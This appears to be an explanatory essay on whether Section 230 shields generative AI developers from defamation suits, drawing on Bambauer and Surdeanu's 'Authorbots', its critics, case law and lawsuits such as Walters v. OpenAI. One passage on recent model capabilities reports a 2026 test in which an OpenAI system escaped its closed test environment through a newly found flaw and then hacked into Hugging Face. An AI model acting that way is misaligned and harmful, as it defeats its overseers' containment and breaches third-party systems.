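# Derek Bambauer on whether Section 230 protects the developers of generative AI

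## Section 230 and the question chatbots raised

Derek Bambauer, an American professor of internet law, argues that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act will often protect the developers of AI chatbots. The 1996 law shields online services from liability for what other people post on them. In *Authorbots*, Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023) expected it to block many claims over the output of ChatGPT and similar programs, and thought this was good on the whole. Most commentators at the time, and the law's principal drafters in Congress, expected it to offer less protection.

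These arguments mostly concern defamation, which is a false statement of fact, communicated to a third party with the required degree of fault, that harms someone's reputation. If Section 230 applies, the injured person cannot sue the company over the statement. If it does not apply, the person can sue but still has to prove defamation.

### What the statute covers

The protection rests on a single sentence, § 230(c)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under that sentence, a provider or user of an interactive computer service may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of material from "another information content provider." Congress defined an interactive computer service as, roughly, anything that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server." It defined an information content provider as anyone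 "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that people receive online.

To rely on that sentence, a defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information must come from another information content provider.

Websites usually meet the service condition easily. The Congressional Research Service, in *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples. The publisher condition is harder to apply because it depends on the legal duty at issue. In a 2009 passage quoted in an opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, the Ninth Circuit told courts to ask whether that duty comes from the defendant's "status or conduct" as a publisher or speaker. The duty in a defamation suit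 plainly does, because defamation requires publication, but the duty in a suit over a broken promise may not.

The remaining condition is the source of the information, which usually decides the matter. Suppose a user named Smith falsely posts on a forum that a local dentist has a conviction for fraud, and the dentist sues the company that runs the forum. Section 230 bars the suit because the forum is an interactive computer service, the suit treats the company as a publisher, and Smith wrote the post. The dentist can still sue Smith. If one of the company's employees had written the same post, the service and the legal claim would be the same, but Section 230 would not protect the company because it supplied the words itself.

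Suppose instead that someone asks a chatbot about the dentist, and the answer mentions the same imaginary conviction. The developer runs a service that many people reach through a server, and the dentist has the same defamation claim. But it is hard to identify anyone in Smith's position. The user only asked a question. The people who wrote the training data, the text from which the model learned, may have written about dentists and about fraud but never about this dentist. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a model draws on other people's text, but its output need not match any of it. Small changes in a prompt can change the answer, and even the same prompt can produce different answers. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) contrasts chatbots with the old division between users who post and platforms that host, since neither the user nor the chatbot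 is the sole speaker.

The words "in whole or in part" weaken the developer's defense. They mean that several parties can be responsible for one piece of information, and each of them is an information content provider. If the definition covered only the main author of a statement, a developer could try to argue that the main author was someone else. As written, showing that the user and the training data contributed to the answer does not help the developer much. The developer has to show that its own part falls short of creating or developing the answer, which is difficult because its program generated the words.

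Another definition helps developers more. Congress counted "access software providers" among interactive computer services, and the term covers providers of software or tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," or that "search, subset, organize, reorganize, or translate" it. A program that condenses other people's writing at least somewhat resembles such tools.

Some claims fall outside Section 230 no matter who wrote the words. The law does not limit federal criminal law or intellectual property law, for example, so a developer cannot use it as a defense in a copyright suit. But defamation is a matter of state law, and Section 230 overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

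### How courts read "development"

As of December 2023, the Supreme Court had never interpreted Section 230, according to the Congressional Research Service. The working definition of "development" comes from lower courts, mainly the federal courts of appeals, in cases about much older kinds of websites.

Congress passed Section 230 in reaction to a 1995 New York decision, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Prodigy ran online bulletin boards and deleted some posts for offensiveness or bad taste. The court reasoned that this made Prodigy a publisher, liable for the defamatory posts it had failed to delete. CompuServe, a competitor, had escaped liability in a similar case because it had no chance to review the material before it went up. Together, the two decisions gave online services a reason not to review what users posted.

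The broad reading of Section 230 goes back to the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997). Days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of an AOL bulletin board advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's number in Seattle. Within a week, Zeran was receiving an abusive call roughly every two minutes. He sued AOL for its delay in removing the posts and lost. The court held that Section 230 bars suits over a publisher's traditional editorial functions, including decisions "whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content."

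Zeran also argued more narrowly that AOL was liable because he had warned it about the posts, just as a bookseller can be liable for selling a book it knows is defamatory. The court replied that such distributors are one kind of publisher, and that liability after a warning would lead services to delete whatever drew a complaint. For chatbot developers, the most interesting word in the decision is probably "alter," because it implies that a service can rework someone's text to some degree without losing protection. But the court was discussing only information that originally came from a third party.

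The Ninth Circuit considered how much reworking is too much in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). The site matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted one. It required subscribers to disclose their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and to state their roommate preferences on the same points. It displayed the answers on profile pages and used them to filter search results and email alerts. Two fair housing groups sued for discrimination.

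The judges saw that reading "develop" in its broadest sense would cover almost anything a website does and so eliminate the immunity, while limiting it to content that originates entirely with the site would make the words "in part" redundant. The court settled on what lawyers now call the material contribution test, under which a website helps to develop unlawful content "if it contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct." Under that test, the court denied Roommates.com immunity for its compulsory questions, the profiles it built from the answers, and its filters, but granted it immunity for the open comments box, where subscribers could write what they liked. The judges also said that an ordinary search engine plays no part in developing unlawful searches, since it does not use unlawful criteria to limit the results. The site ultimately escaped liability because, as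 Bambauer and Surdeanu note, the courts later read the Fair Housing Act as not covering the rental of rooms.

A year later, the Tenth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc* (2009) dealt with a website that sold information from confidential telephone records. Accusearch paid outside researchers to get the records, and according to the Student Press Law Center's *Web site operator liable for encouraging third-party publication of illicit content* (2009), the court found that the company knew the researchers were using fraud or other illegal means. The court denied Accusearch protection. It held that a service is responsible for developing offensive content only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content," so a service whose conduct is neutral toward the offensiveness is not responsible.

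In *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit*, the internet law scholar Eric Goldman highlights how the judges distinguished an earlier case, in which AOL had republished inaccurate stock quotes and kept its protection. AOL had not asked its suppliers for false figures, whereas Accusearch had asked for records that it knew were illegal to obtain. The comparison with AOL helps chatbot developers on intent, since no developer asks its model for libel. It is weaker on the source of the content, because AOL's figures came from an outside supplier and a chatbot's sentences come from the developer's own product.

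The neutral tools idea comes from the same group of cases. In *Universal Communication Systems v. Lycos* (2007), a company sued the operator of a financial message board over false and disparaging posts by pseudonymous users, arguing that the site's design had helped them. The First Circuit sided with Lycos, reasoning that standard website features with both lawful and unlawful potential do not make the operator responsible for what users do with them. Bambauer and Surdeanu compare this to the law on other dual-use devices, under which only the user is liable if nobody designed the tool specifically for unlawful results. The boundaries are vague, though. Goldman counted five uses of "neutral tools" in the Roommates.com opinion but found no definition.

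In all of these cases, someone outside the company had written, chosen or fetched the information, and the parties disputed what the service had added. With a chatbot, there may be no such person. If a court decides that the developer *created* the answer, it need not ask about material contribution or neutral tools, a possibility the Congressional Research Service also raises. The precedents on "development" help a developer only if it first persuades the court that the information came from someone else.

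### Justice Gorsuch's question

The issue came up briefly at the Supreme Court on February 21, 2023, in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case that did not involve AI chatbots. The family of a woman killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015 wanted to hold Google liable because YouTube had recommended the group's videos.

According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch started from the definition of an access software provider. He asked the family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, to assume that a company that picks, chooses, analyzes or digests content keeps its protection, and that it becomes a content provider only if it does more than that. He then suggested that the Ninth Circuit's neutral tools rule might be wrong, because artificial intelligence can generate content even when it follows neutral rules. He said it "generates poetry, it generates polemics today,"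 which goes beyond picking and choosing, "and that is not protected."

Gorsuch's remark is weaker evidence of how he would rule on chatbots than people have often taken it to be. He offered the point as his understanding of Schnapper's argument, followed it with "let's assume that's right," and then asked what it would mean for YouTube's recommendations. Schnapper answered that it was not his side's theory, though he was happy to take it.

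Another exchange that morning may be more useful to developers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out that choosing and organizing content is part of what makes a website an interactive computer service, so the statute would defeat itself if the same activity also removed the website's protection. Schnapper replied that the list of activities applies only to providers of software, and that YouTube is not one. A chatbot developer could use Kavanaugh's point to defend answers that summarize existing text, but the point is much harder to extend to a poem or to a claim about a fraud conviction that nobody had ever reported.

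The Court resolved the case in May 2023 without deciding what Section 230 covers. By then, others had taken up the side question. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, hosted a debate between Matt Perault, who had argued there that the law would not cover a model's output, and Jess Miers, who argued that it would. The *Journal of Free Speech Law* held a symposium on chatbot liability, in which the law professor Eugene Volokh was among those who doubted that Section 230 would apply, and Bambauer took the other side.

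### Bambauer's work and what he has said

Before turning to law, Bambauer worked at Lotus Development, part of IBM, from 1996 to 2001 and became a principal systems engineer. After law school he spent two years as a research fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center, where he led a team that studied how governments around the world filter the internet. He has taught law since 2006, including at the University of Arizona from 2012 and at the University of Florida since 2023. He writes mostly about internet censorship, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

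Derek Bambauer has said fairly little about whether Section 230 protects the developers of generative AI. The main source is "Authorbots," a thirteen-page essay in the *Journal of Free Speech Law* that he wrote with Mihai Surdeanu, a computer scientist at Arizona. The two also discussed the subject on the podcast episode *Large Language Negligence* (Patja, Rozenshtein and colleagues, June 23, 2023) with the law professor Jane Bambauer, whose own paper dealt with negligence. Before these, Derek Bambauer wrote essays on Section 230 reform, and he later wrote two with Melanie Teplinsky on liability for insecure software.

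Bambauer's 2025 CV lists no later publication or talk specifically on Section 230 and AI, and his more recent writing on AI is largely about copyright. He came closest to returning to the subject at an April 2024 symposium, where he commented on another scholar's proposal to apply products liability to AI. His stated position therefore dates from the first half of 2023, when GPT-4 was at most a few months old.

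## Bambauer's answer in four cases

Bambauer and Surdeanu think that whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's false statement depends on where the statement came from, and they work through four possibilities. Patja and colleagues likewise introduced the June 2023 podcast as a discussion of when the law might shield a language model's output.

To compare the four cases, suppose a chatbot falsely tells someone that Joan Pickett, an accountant, embezzled money from her clients. The same words could appear on the screen in each case, but they would get there in different ways.

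### A claim with no source

Suppose that nothing in the training data connects Pickett with theft. The model may have hallucinated the charge, either by confusing her with another accountant or by inventing it. *Where's the Liability for Harmful AI Speech?* (2024) points out that ChatGPT often makes false factual claims that may never have appeared in its training data. Bambauer and Surdeanu think that in this case the chatbot is probably an information content provider, at least in part, and that Section 230 does not apply. They therefore agree with the prevailing view in the situation that probably worries people most.

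They still doubt that Pickett would win. Defamation requires at least negligence, and they write that "measuring mental state is impossible when there is no mind." They add that no human chose to produce the statement, while tort law generally requires a voluntary act that caused the harm. Both points concern defamation law rather than Section 230, and in both they look for fault in the program. A court could instead examine what the company's employees knew and did, which is closer to Volokh's approach.

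### A claim that somebody else made

Now suppose a blogger falsely wrote that Pickett had drained her clients' accounts, and the post was in the training data. The chatbot's output rewords the claim, calling her an embezzler. Bambauer and Surdeanu expect Section 230 to protect this answer. They say that most precedents treat restating and summarizing as a publisher's ordinary work, and that the chatbot has added no new meaning.

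In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), one of the decisions they cite, the Sixth Circuit protected Google even though a search result had shown a man's name right after words about indecency with a child. Those words belonged to a different case listed on the same page. But somebody else had written every word of the excerpt, on a page the judges could read.

Section 230 protects the developer only if the chatbot preserves the meaning of what the blogger wrote. If the blogger had written that Pickett's firm dismissed a bookkeeper for embezzlement, and the chatbot then accused Pickett herself of embezzlement, the accusation would be new and her case would be one of hallucination.

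The advocacy group Public Knowledge, in *Sorry Sydney*, rejects the comparison with publishers altogether. It argues that a model transforms its training text so thoroughly that the output is new information. At most, the developer creates the output together with the people who wrote that text and perhaps the user, and Section 230 does not protect a co-creator. The group adds that the law is not an "I read it on the internet so don't blame me!" statute. The argument is persuasive for answers that blend many sources into something none of them contained, but less so in Pickett's case, because the blogger made the accusation and the developer's program only reworded it.

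Bambauer and Surdeanu think the same defense is stronger if the chatbot repeats the blogger's sentence almost word for word. They admit that the model might have generated the sentence itself and matched the blogger's by accident, and that a formalist court could then treat the chatbot as the provider. But they think an accidental match would be nearly impossible to prove. ChatGPT did not track where its answers came from, and they expected logging the tokens (word fragments) behind each answer to soon become unwieldy and expensive. Courts would therefore probably treat a matching sentence as retrieved, "whatever the underlying mechanics of the code may be."

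They also see a useful incentive here. When Pickett complains, the developer has a reason to search its training data for the blogger's post, because finding it secures the immunity. The developer can then delete the post. This would mainly help with later models, though, because deleting the post does not remove what an existing model has already learned from it.

### A claim that the user asked for

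Suppose instead that the chatbot answers "Who is Joan Pickett?" harmlessly, but another user types "How did Joan Pickett steal from her clients?" and gets a detailed account of the theft. Bambauer and Surdeanu knew of no decision on similar facts and left the outcome open. A court might find that the chatbot had made a material contribution to the defamatory answer, or it might call the chatbot a neutral tool and hold only the user responsible. They thought this would depend partly on how often the program produces libel in response to neutral questions, and also on whether judges saw a chatbot as another standard web feature or as something too new and interactive for the old rule.

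They think the user faces more legal risk here than people commonly assume. Someone who supplies the accusation is an information content provider and has no immunity for it. Pickett would still have to show that the user passed the answer on to somebody else, although a person reading over the user's shoulder might be enough. Because she is a private figure, she would probably also have to show that the user was at least negligent about the truth. Pickett might have to sue the user and the developer together, and the court would have to decide how much each contributed.

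That may be harder than it sounds, because a leading question usually supplies only part of the libel. The user in this example contributed only the idea that Pickett stole. If the answer adds that she took $400,000 from a dentist over three years, those details came from the model and have no source. By the essay's reasoning, the developer could lose its protection for the details even if the user is responsible for the accusation.

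### The people who train the model

Before discussing the four cases, Bambauer and Surdeanu concede a point that could change the outcome in most of them. OpenAI has people decide what goes into the training data and rank the model's answers so that the model learns which are better. They write that these trainers "might plausibly be seen as creating or developing" the answers, at least in part, and that the trainers' work "might well place OpenAI outside Section 230's safe harbors." They do not return to this point when they discuss the four cases.

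The broadest reading of the concession leaves developers with no protection. Every answer comes from a model that people trained, so if training alone made OpenAI a part-developer of one answer, OpenAI would be a part-developer of every answer, including one that copies a blogger's sentence exactly.

Under the material contribution test, the developer's role in training weakens its defense only to a limited extent. An employee who adds a large batch of web pages to the training data does not make the post about Pickett false, and the statute lists picking and choosing content among the functions of a protected service. The rankings did not add the accusation either. According to Bambauer and Surdeanu, the rankings were meant to reduce offensive and incorrect statements. The defense is therefore fairly strong for copied claims, and also for restated claims if the training did not lead the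 model to change their meaning.

The concession does more harm where the user asked a leading question. The essay describes ChatGPT as "a pleaser" whose answers follow the slant of the question. If the people ranking answers preferred those that agreed with the user, they helped train the model to give the kind of answer that injured Pickett, which makes it harder to call the program a neutral tool. The authors could not say how much the rankings had affected the model, because OpenAI keeps that part of its system proprietary. A plaintiff would probably need the company's internal records to find out.

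### Is the provider the chatbot or the company?

Bambauer and Surdeanu usually write as if the chatbot itself were the defendant. They ask whether ChatGPT is a speaker and whether it is an information content provider. They also call it a "fiction" to treat OpenAI, or a company hosting the software, as the speaker of a false statement. But Pickett cannot sue ChatGPT. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines a provider as a "person or entity," and a computer program is not obviously either.

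This matters most for the hallucinated claim, because a literal reading would reverse the essay's conclusion. If ChatGPT is a provider separate from OpenAI, the charge against Pickett came from *another* provider, as the statute requires, and OpenAI is immune. But Bambauer and Surdeanu conclude that Section 230 does not apply, which makes sense only if ChatGPT's output counts as OpenAI's own.

It is then odd that the essay calls OpenAI's role as speaker a fiction. It probably uses the word narrowly, since the word appears in a passage about negligence. A company can be responsible for creating a sentence that none of its employees intended or knew about. On that reading, the essay is consistent, because responsibility for the words decides whether OpenAI has immunity, and state of mind matters only afterwards, when a court decides whether the statement was defamatory. A court might also say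 that nobody provided the hallucination, but that would not help OpenAI, because there would be no other provider.

A ruling under a different law suggests that courts will not treat the program as a separate person. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon's site for users, under the federal computer hacking statute. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against Perplexity, as Mike Masnick reported on the technology policy site Techdirt. The statute applies to "whoever" gains access to a computer, and the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." Section 230's "person or entity" is a little wider, but it is unlikely to include software that cannot own property or appear in court. That leaves the developer, the user and the people who wrote the training data.

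The same ruling gives developers an argument about leading questions. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the key fact for the judges was that the users themselves accessed Amazon, through their own computers. A developer could argue by analogy that a user who demands an account of Pickett's thefts is the one making the accusation. The analogy fails for a neutral question such as who Pickett is, because the user has not chosen the answer in the way that someone who tells an assistant to buy toilet paper has chosen what it will do.

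### What has changed since 2023

The essay's account of the technology is badly out of date. Bambauer and Surdeanu wrote, "People reason; GPTs regurgitate." They compared ChatGPT to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks of a ready-made story, and suggested that it did well on bar exam questions partly because it had trained on old exams. Current models reason and produce new results. In one 2026 test that Techdirt describes, an OpenAI system found a previously unknown software flaw, which it could not have repeated from its training data. It used the flaw to escape the closed environment in which the company was testing it, then hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

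Better reasoning does not help developers under Section 230, and it may well hurt them. A model might learn from one document that Pickett resigned in March and from another that auditors found money missing in April, and conclude that she took it. Neither document makes that accusation. Since the essay considers restatements protected only because they add no new meaning, this inference must be classed with hallucinations as unprotected. The unprotected category therefore grows to include mistaken conclusions as well as the random errors that Bambauer and Surdeanu had in mind when they compared ChatGPT to monkeys who type long enough to produce any text.

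Their claim that nobody can prove where an answer came from also needs qualifying. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds the longest passages of an answer that also occur word for word in the model's training data. The tool needs no log of how the model produced the answer. It indexes the data in advance by sorting every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so that a computer can find any phrase quickly, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. For OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it searched 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

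*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies the method to a model's short biography of the singer Celine Dion. It finds matches for several fragments, including one with her date of birth and another with her hometown. Such matches would prove little for Pickett, because many documents contain the words "embezzled money from clients" and the question is whether any of them is about her. The tool also requires the training data, which usually only the developer has. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer.

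How strongly a match indicates memorization depends heavily on its length. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave an OLMo model the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones it could not have seen, then checked whether it reproduced the rest word for word. The table shows the share of training passages it reproduced and how often the same test flags text the model never saw.

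| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent copying at ten tokens could therefore occur because the text is predictable. A sentence calling Pickett an embezzler is not much longer than ten tokens, so a match would be fairly weak evidence that the model had memorized it.

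The same researchers offer a better test, which compares how likely the model is to produce a given sentence with how likely it is to produce similar sentences that it cannot have seen. A much higher likelihood for the given sentence is good evidence of memorization, and a developer could use it to show that its model had copied the blogger. Cooper and colleagues stress that failing the test is not evidence against memorization, so Pickett could not use a low score to show that the model had not copied the blogger. Bambauer and Surdeanu were therefore right that independent creation is very hard to prove.

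It is less clear that this helps the developer. Courts generally treat Section 230 as an affirmative defense, which the defendant has to establish, so if the origin of the sentence is unknowable, the developer should lose. The developer's best response is to produce the blogger's post, which would probably satisfy most judges. But it might hesitate to argue that its model memorizes training data, because copyright plaintiffs could use the same evidence and Section 230 does not apply to their claims.

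Word-for-word copying is probably also rare for someone like Pickett. When Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on whole books, they found evidence that it had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, although it would output only 12.3% verbatim within 100,000 attempts. They found practically no memorization of another book, *Killer Instinct*, which an obscure blog post is more likely to resemble. The results also raise a difficulty for the essay, which set aside liability for offline material on the ground that ChatGPT had trained only on text available via the internet. Llama's training data included a large collection of books, whose authors may never have offered them for publication online.

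Reworded claims are harder to trace than copied ones. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on very short pieces of code but fell far behind a rival method on pieces longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables, because each new name interrupted the match. Paraphrase should have a similar effect on prose. When a name is unusual, the developer can simply search the training data for it, in this case "Joan Pickett", and have someone read the results. If no document accuses her of anything, it is hard to maintain that the chatbot was merely summarizing.

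The biggest change in the developers' favor is that many chatbots now look things up. In 2023 Bambauer and Surdeanu could write that ChatGPT, unlike Google, was not an information retrieval tool. Systems such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews now fetch relevant documents and write an answer from them, as Liu and colleagues explain. If such a system finds the blogger's post, condenses it and links to it, there is an identifiable author and a record of the source. This fits the essay's argument about restated claims better than anything ChatGPT did in 2023, and it resembles the picking and digesting of content that the statute describes. More output therefore falls into the protected category, as long as the answer is faithful to its sources.

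Some AI answers make claims that their linked sources don't support. In a 2026 German case that Glyn Moody reported on Techdirt, Google's AI Overviews had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. The court found that the system had confused them with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. Under the essay's scheme, this is a hallucination, even though the answer included links. The links would also make it easier for someone in Pickett's position to prove that the accusation was new, since she could show that none of the cited pages mentions embezzlement.

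## How other lawyers and the courts answered

Bambauer's critics mostly agree with him that Section 230 does not protect a developer when its chatbot hallucinates, such as by inventing an accusation. In 2023 Jess Miers thought the law covered inventions too, but she has since changed her mind. The critics disagree with Bambauer about answers that copy or reword what somebody else wrote.

### The chatbot as co-author

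Matt Perault, who then ran a technology policy center at the University of North Carolina, argued that the statute denies protection to anyone partly responsible for creating or developing the information, and that ChatGPT is partly responsible for its answers. Miers rebutted his argument in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She wrote that Perault saw ChatGPT as a "co-creator (or material contributor)" of its output, which could make it the content provider when an answer causes harm.

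Bambauer accepts the first premise. He accepts the second for a hallucinated answer, but not for one that rewords an existing accusation. A program can help write a sentence without adding anything that makes it unlawful. In the earlier example, the chatbot chose the word "embezzler," but the blogger had already accused Joan Pickett of embezzlement. A defender of Perault could answer that writing a new sentence is "creation," so the material contribution test does not apply.

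Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who drafted Section 230 together, are also skeptical that it covers generative AI, according to *Cox and Wyden on Section 230 and Generative AI* (Jurecic, Perault and colleagues, 2023). *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes a fuller explanation that Cox gave the Washington Post. He said that a protected service "must not have contributed to the creation or development" of the content, so a company whose chatbot creates something illegal has no defense under the law.

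Cox states the rule more strictly than courts apply it. In Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the website had contributed to the *illegality* of the content, and Bambauer's argument that Section 230 protects reworded claims depends on that difference. Judges also tend to give little weight to what lawmakers say about a statute decades after passing it. Still, the drafters' skepticism makes it harder for developers to argue that Congress wanted this result.

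### Miers's argument and her change of mind

Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, made the broadest case for protection. She argued in March 2023 that everything in a chatbot's answer comes from outside the company. The user supplies the prompt, without which ChatGPT produces nothing, and the web supplies the text. She described the program's own part as "simply an algorithmic augmentation of third-party content" and said courts had protected such augmentation before.

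Miers's best precedents were about search engines. Besides the Google excerpt in *O'Kroley*, she cited *Obado v. Magedson*, in which a man complained about suggested search terms that paired his name with the word "criminal." The court protected the suggestions because they showed "only that other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name" with such terms. She also compared ChatGPT to the open comments box on Roommates.com, for which the site kept its immunity.

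Bambauer also relies on the search cases, but only for answers that preserve the meaning of a source. The reasoning in *Obado* supports his narrower reading. A search engine suggests "Obado criminal" because people have already put those words together, but nobody has connected the victim of a hallucination with the crime. The comments box is a weak comparison for the same reason, since it displayed what subscribers typed, whereas a chatbot supplies the story itself when it answers "Who is Joan Pickett?" with a tale of embezzlement.

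Miers quickly gave up part of the argument when a reader asked in the comments about an AI that reaches a conclusion nobody had published. She replied that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that she preferred to say the user who writes the prompt is the original content provider. Her alternative works best in Bambauer's third case, where the user asks for the accusation, and he left that case open. It is a much weaker defense for a developer whose chatbot libels someone in response to a neutral question.

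By early 2026, Miers was a law professor at the University of Akron and had reversed her position. She told Brown that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' intentions. She now thinks this makes the companies "at least partial 'creators'" of the output and puts them outside Section 230. She would like a new immunity designed for generative AI, and finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them.

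In 2023, Bambauer argued for less protection than Miers did, but his published position now gives developers more protection than hers does. Her new premise resembles his concession about the people who train the model, but she takes it further. If training makes every answer the developer's expression, then a reworded accusation is the developer's expression as much as an invented one is. But a developer who controls a chatbot's tone and safeguards does not thereby supply the accusation against Pickett.

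### Volokh's narrower disagreement

Eugene Volokh's conclusion sounds like the opposite of Bambauer's. He explains it in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, a Volokh Conspiracy post taken from a draft of his paper "Large Libel Models?" He starts with *Zeran*, where the Fourth Circuit said that Congress had chosen to protect companies that serve as intermediaries for other people's messages. He argues that a company is not an intermediary for a message that no third party expressed. If its program makes a false accusation "out of text that entirely lacks such accusations," the company has materially contributed to what is unlawful about it.

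Volokh thinks an AI company should have no immunity when its program assembles a new libel from words in its training data, just as a blogger would have none for assembling one from single words taken from many different pages. Courts have given immunity to bloggers who copy and paste somebody else's online text into their own posts. Volokh expects developers to reply that every word of the output derives from the training data, but people also learn their words from what they read.

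He adds two reasons why this result is fair. First, people who find a defamatory blog post through Google recognize it as the blogger's speech, but they associate a chatbot's answer with the program, and the program's reputation may make the statement more damaging. Second, the victim in an ordinary Section 230 case can at least in theory sue the author, whereas immunity for AI libels would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone."

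In a footnote, however, Volokh cites Bambauer's essay and accepts that a program "may still be immune" if it accurately restates or summarizes its training data, even in different words. He says he is writing about programs that produce "new semantic content," a phrase he takes from Bambauer. Both therefore distinguish restatements from new content in about the same way, although Volokh is less sure that restatements are immune. His point about recourse fits this distinction, since the victim of a restatement can sue whoever made the original claim, if she can find them, while the victim of a hallucination can sue only the company.

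Their larger disagreement is about fault. Bambauer and Surdeanu doubted that anyone could prove negligence by a program with no mind. In his paper, Volokh looks at the company instead and argues that a developer can be at fault if it learns of a specific libel and lets its program keep repeating it. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (July 2026), he discussed a pending lawsuit and still held that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

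### Lawsuits over invented accusations

The best-known American suits over chatbot libel all fit the first case Bambauer considers, in which the accusation has no source. No ruling in these suits has depended on Section 230.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes *Walters v. OpenAI* as apparently the first of its kind. A journalist, Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT wrongly said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. Within 90 minutes, Riehl had worked out that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog.

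A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, on three grounds. The first, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. The other two were fault and damages. Walters had argued that OpenAI was at fault because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate. The judge found no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this answer would probably be false. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that she also gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations.

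OpenAI had earlier asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Riehl knew the answer was false and that the terms of use warned about errors (Ballard Spahr, 2024). It also called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" whose output belongs to the user (Knowing Machines, 2024). This resembles Miers's argument that the user is the content provider, but OpenAI used it to deny that it had published anything. The outcome matches Bambauer and Surdeanu's prediction that plaintiffs would struggle even if Section 230 did not block their claims. The reasoning matches less well, because the judge examined what people at OpenAI knew and did, and did not treat the program's lack of a mind as decisive.

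Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, has a stronger claim of real harm. PPC Land reports that customers canceled contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a suit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it. Google's AI Overviews cited web pages for the statement, but the complaint alleges that none of those pages contained it, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. If so, Bambauer's restatement defense would not help Google.

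The main ruling so far is about which court should hear the case, so the judge did not have to consider Section 230. In January 2026, the federal judge held that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains. Google had received the complaint the previous March, with a letter that put the plaintiff's 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware case, Adams (2026) refused on July 24 to dismiss a suit by Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and political activist. Starbuck lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made from August to October 2025, including that he had been accused of rape and had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that the tools invented these stories and the sources they cited. Google does not contend that the statements are true. It argued that Starbuck had failed to allege damages, publication to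 other people, or actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. It did not argue that Section 230 protected it.

Adams rejected all three under Delaware's lenient rule that a claim can proceed if success is possible. Her discussion of malice is the most relevant to Bambauer. In a suit against an organization, the plaintiff has to prove malice by the individuals responsible for the publication. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements. Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped them but did nothing. If Starbuck can prove this, he can show fault without proving anything about a program's state of mind.

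Google could still plead Section 230 later, and Starbuck's side has prepared for that. In February 2026, his lawyer argued in the Daily Journal that the argument that a chatbot is "remixing" its training data should fail when the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood did not exist before. Bambauer would agree, and this may be one reason developers have held the defense back, since hallucinations are the worst facts on which to test it.

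In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia alleges that a chatbot on the Character.AI app contributed to her teenage son's suicide. The lawsuit fits none of Bambauer's four cases because it is not about a false statement. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida denied the motions to dismiss almost entirely, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. Character Technologies had relied on the First Amendment and did not invoke Section 230. The two defenses are awkward to combine, because calling a chatbot's words protected expression raises the question of whose expression it is, and Section 230 helps the company only if the expression is someone else's.

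### The closest ruling on Section 230

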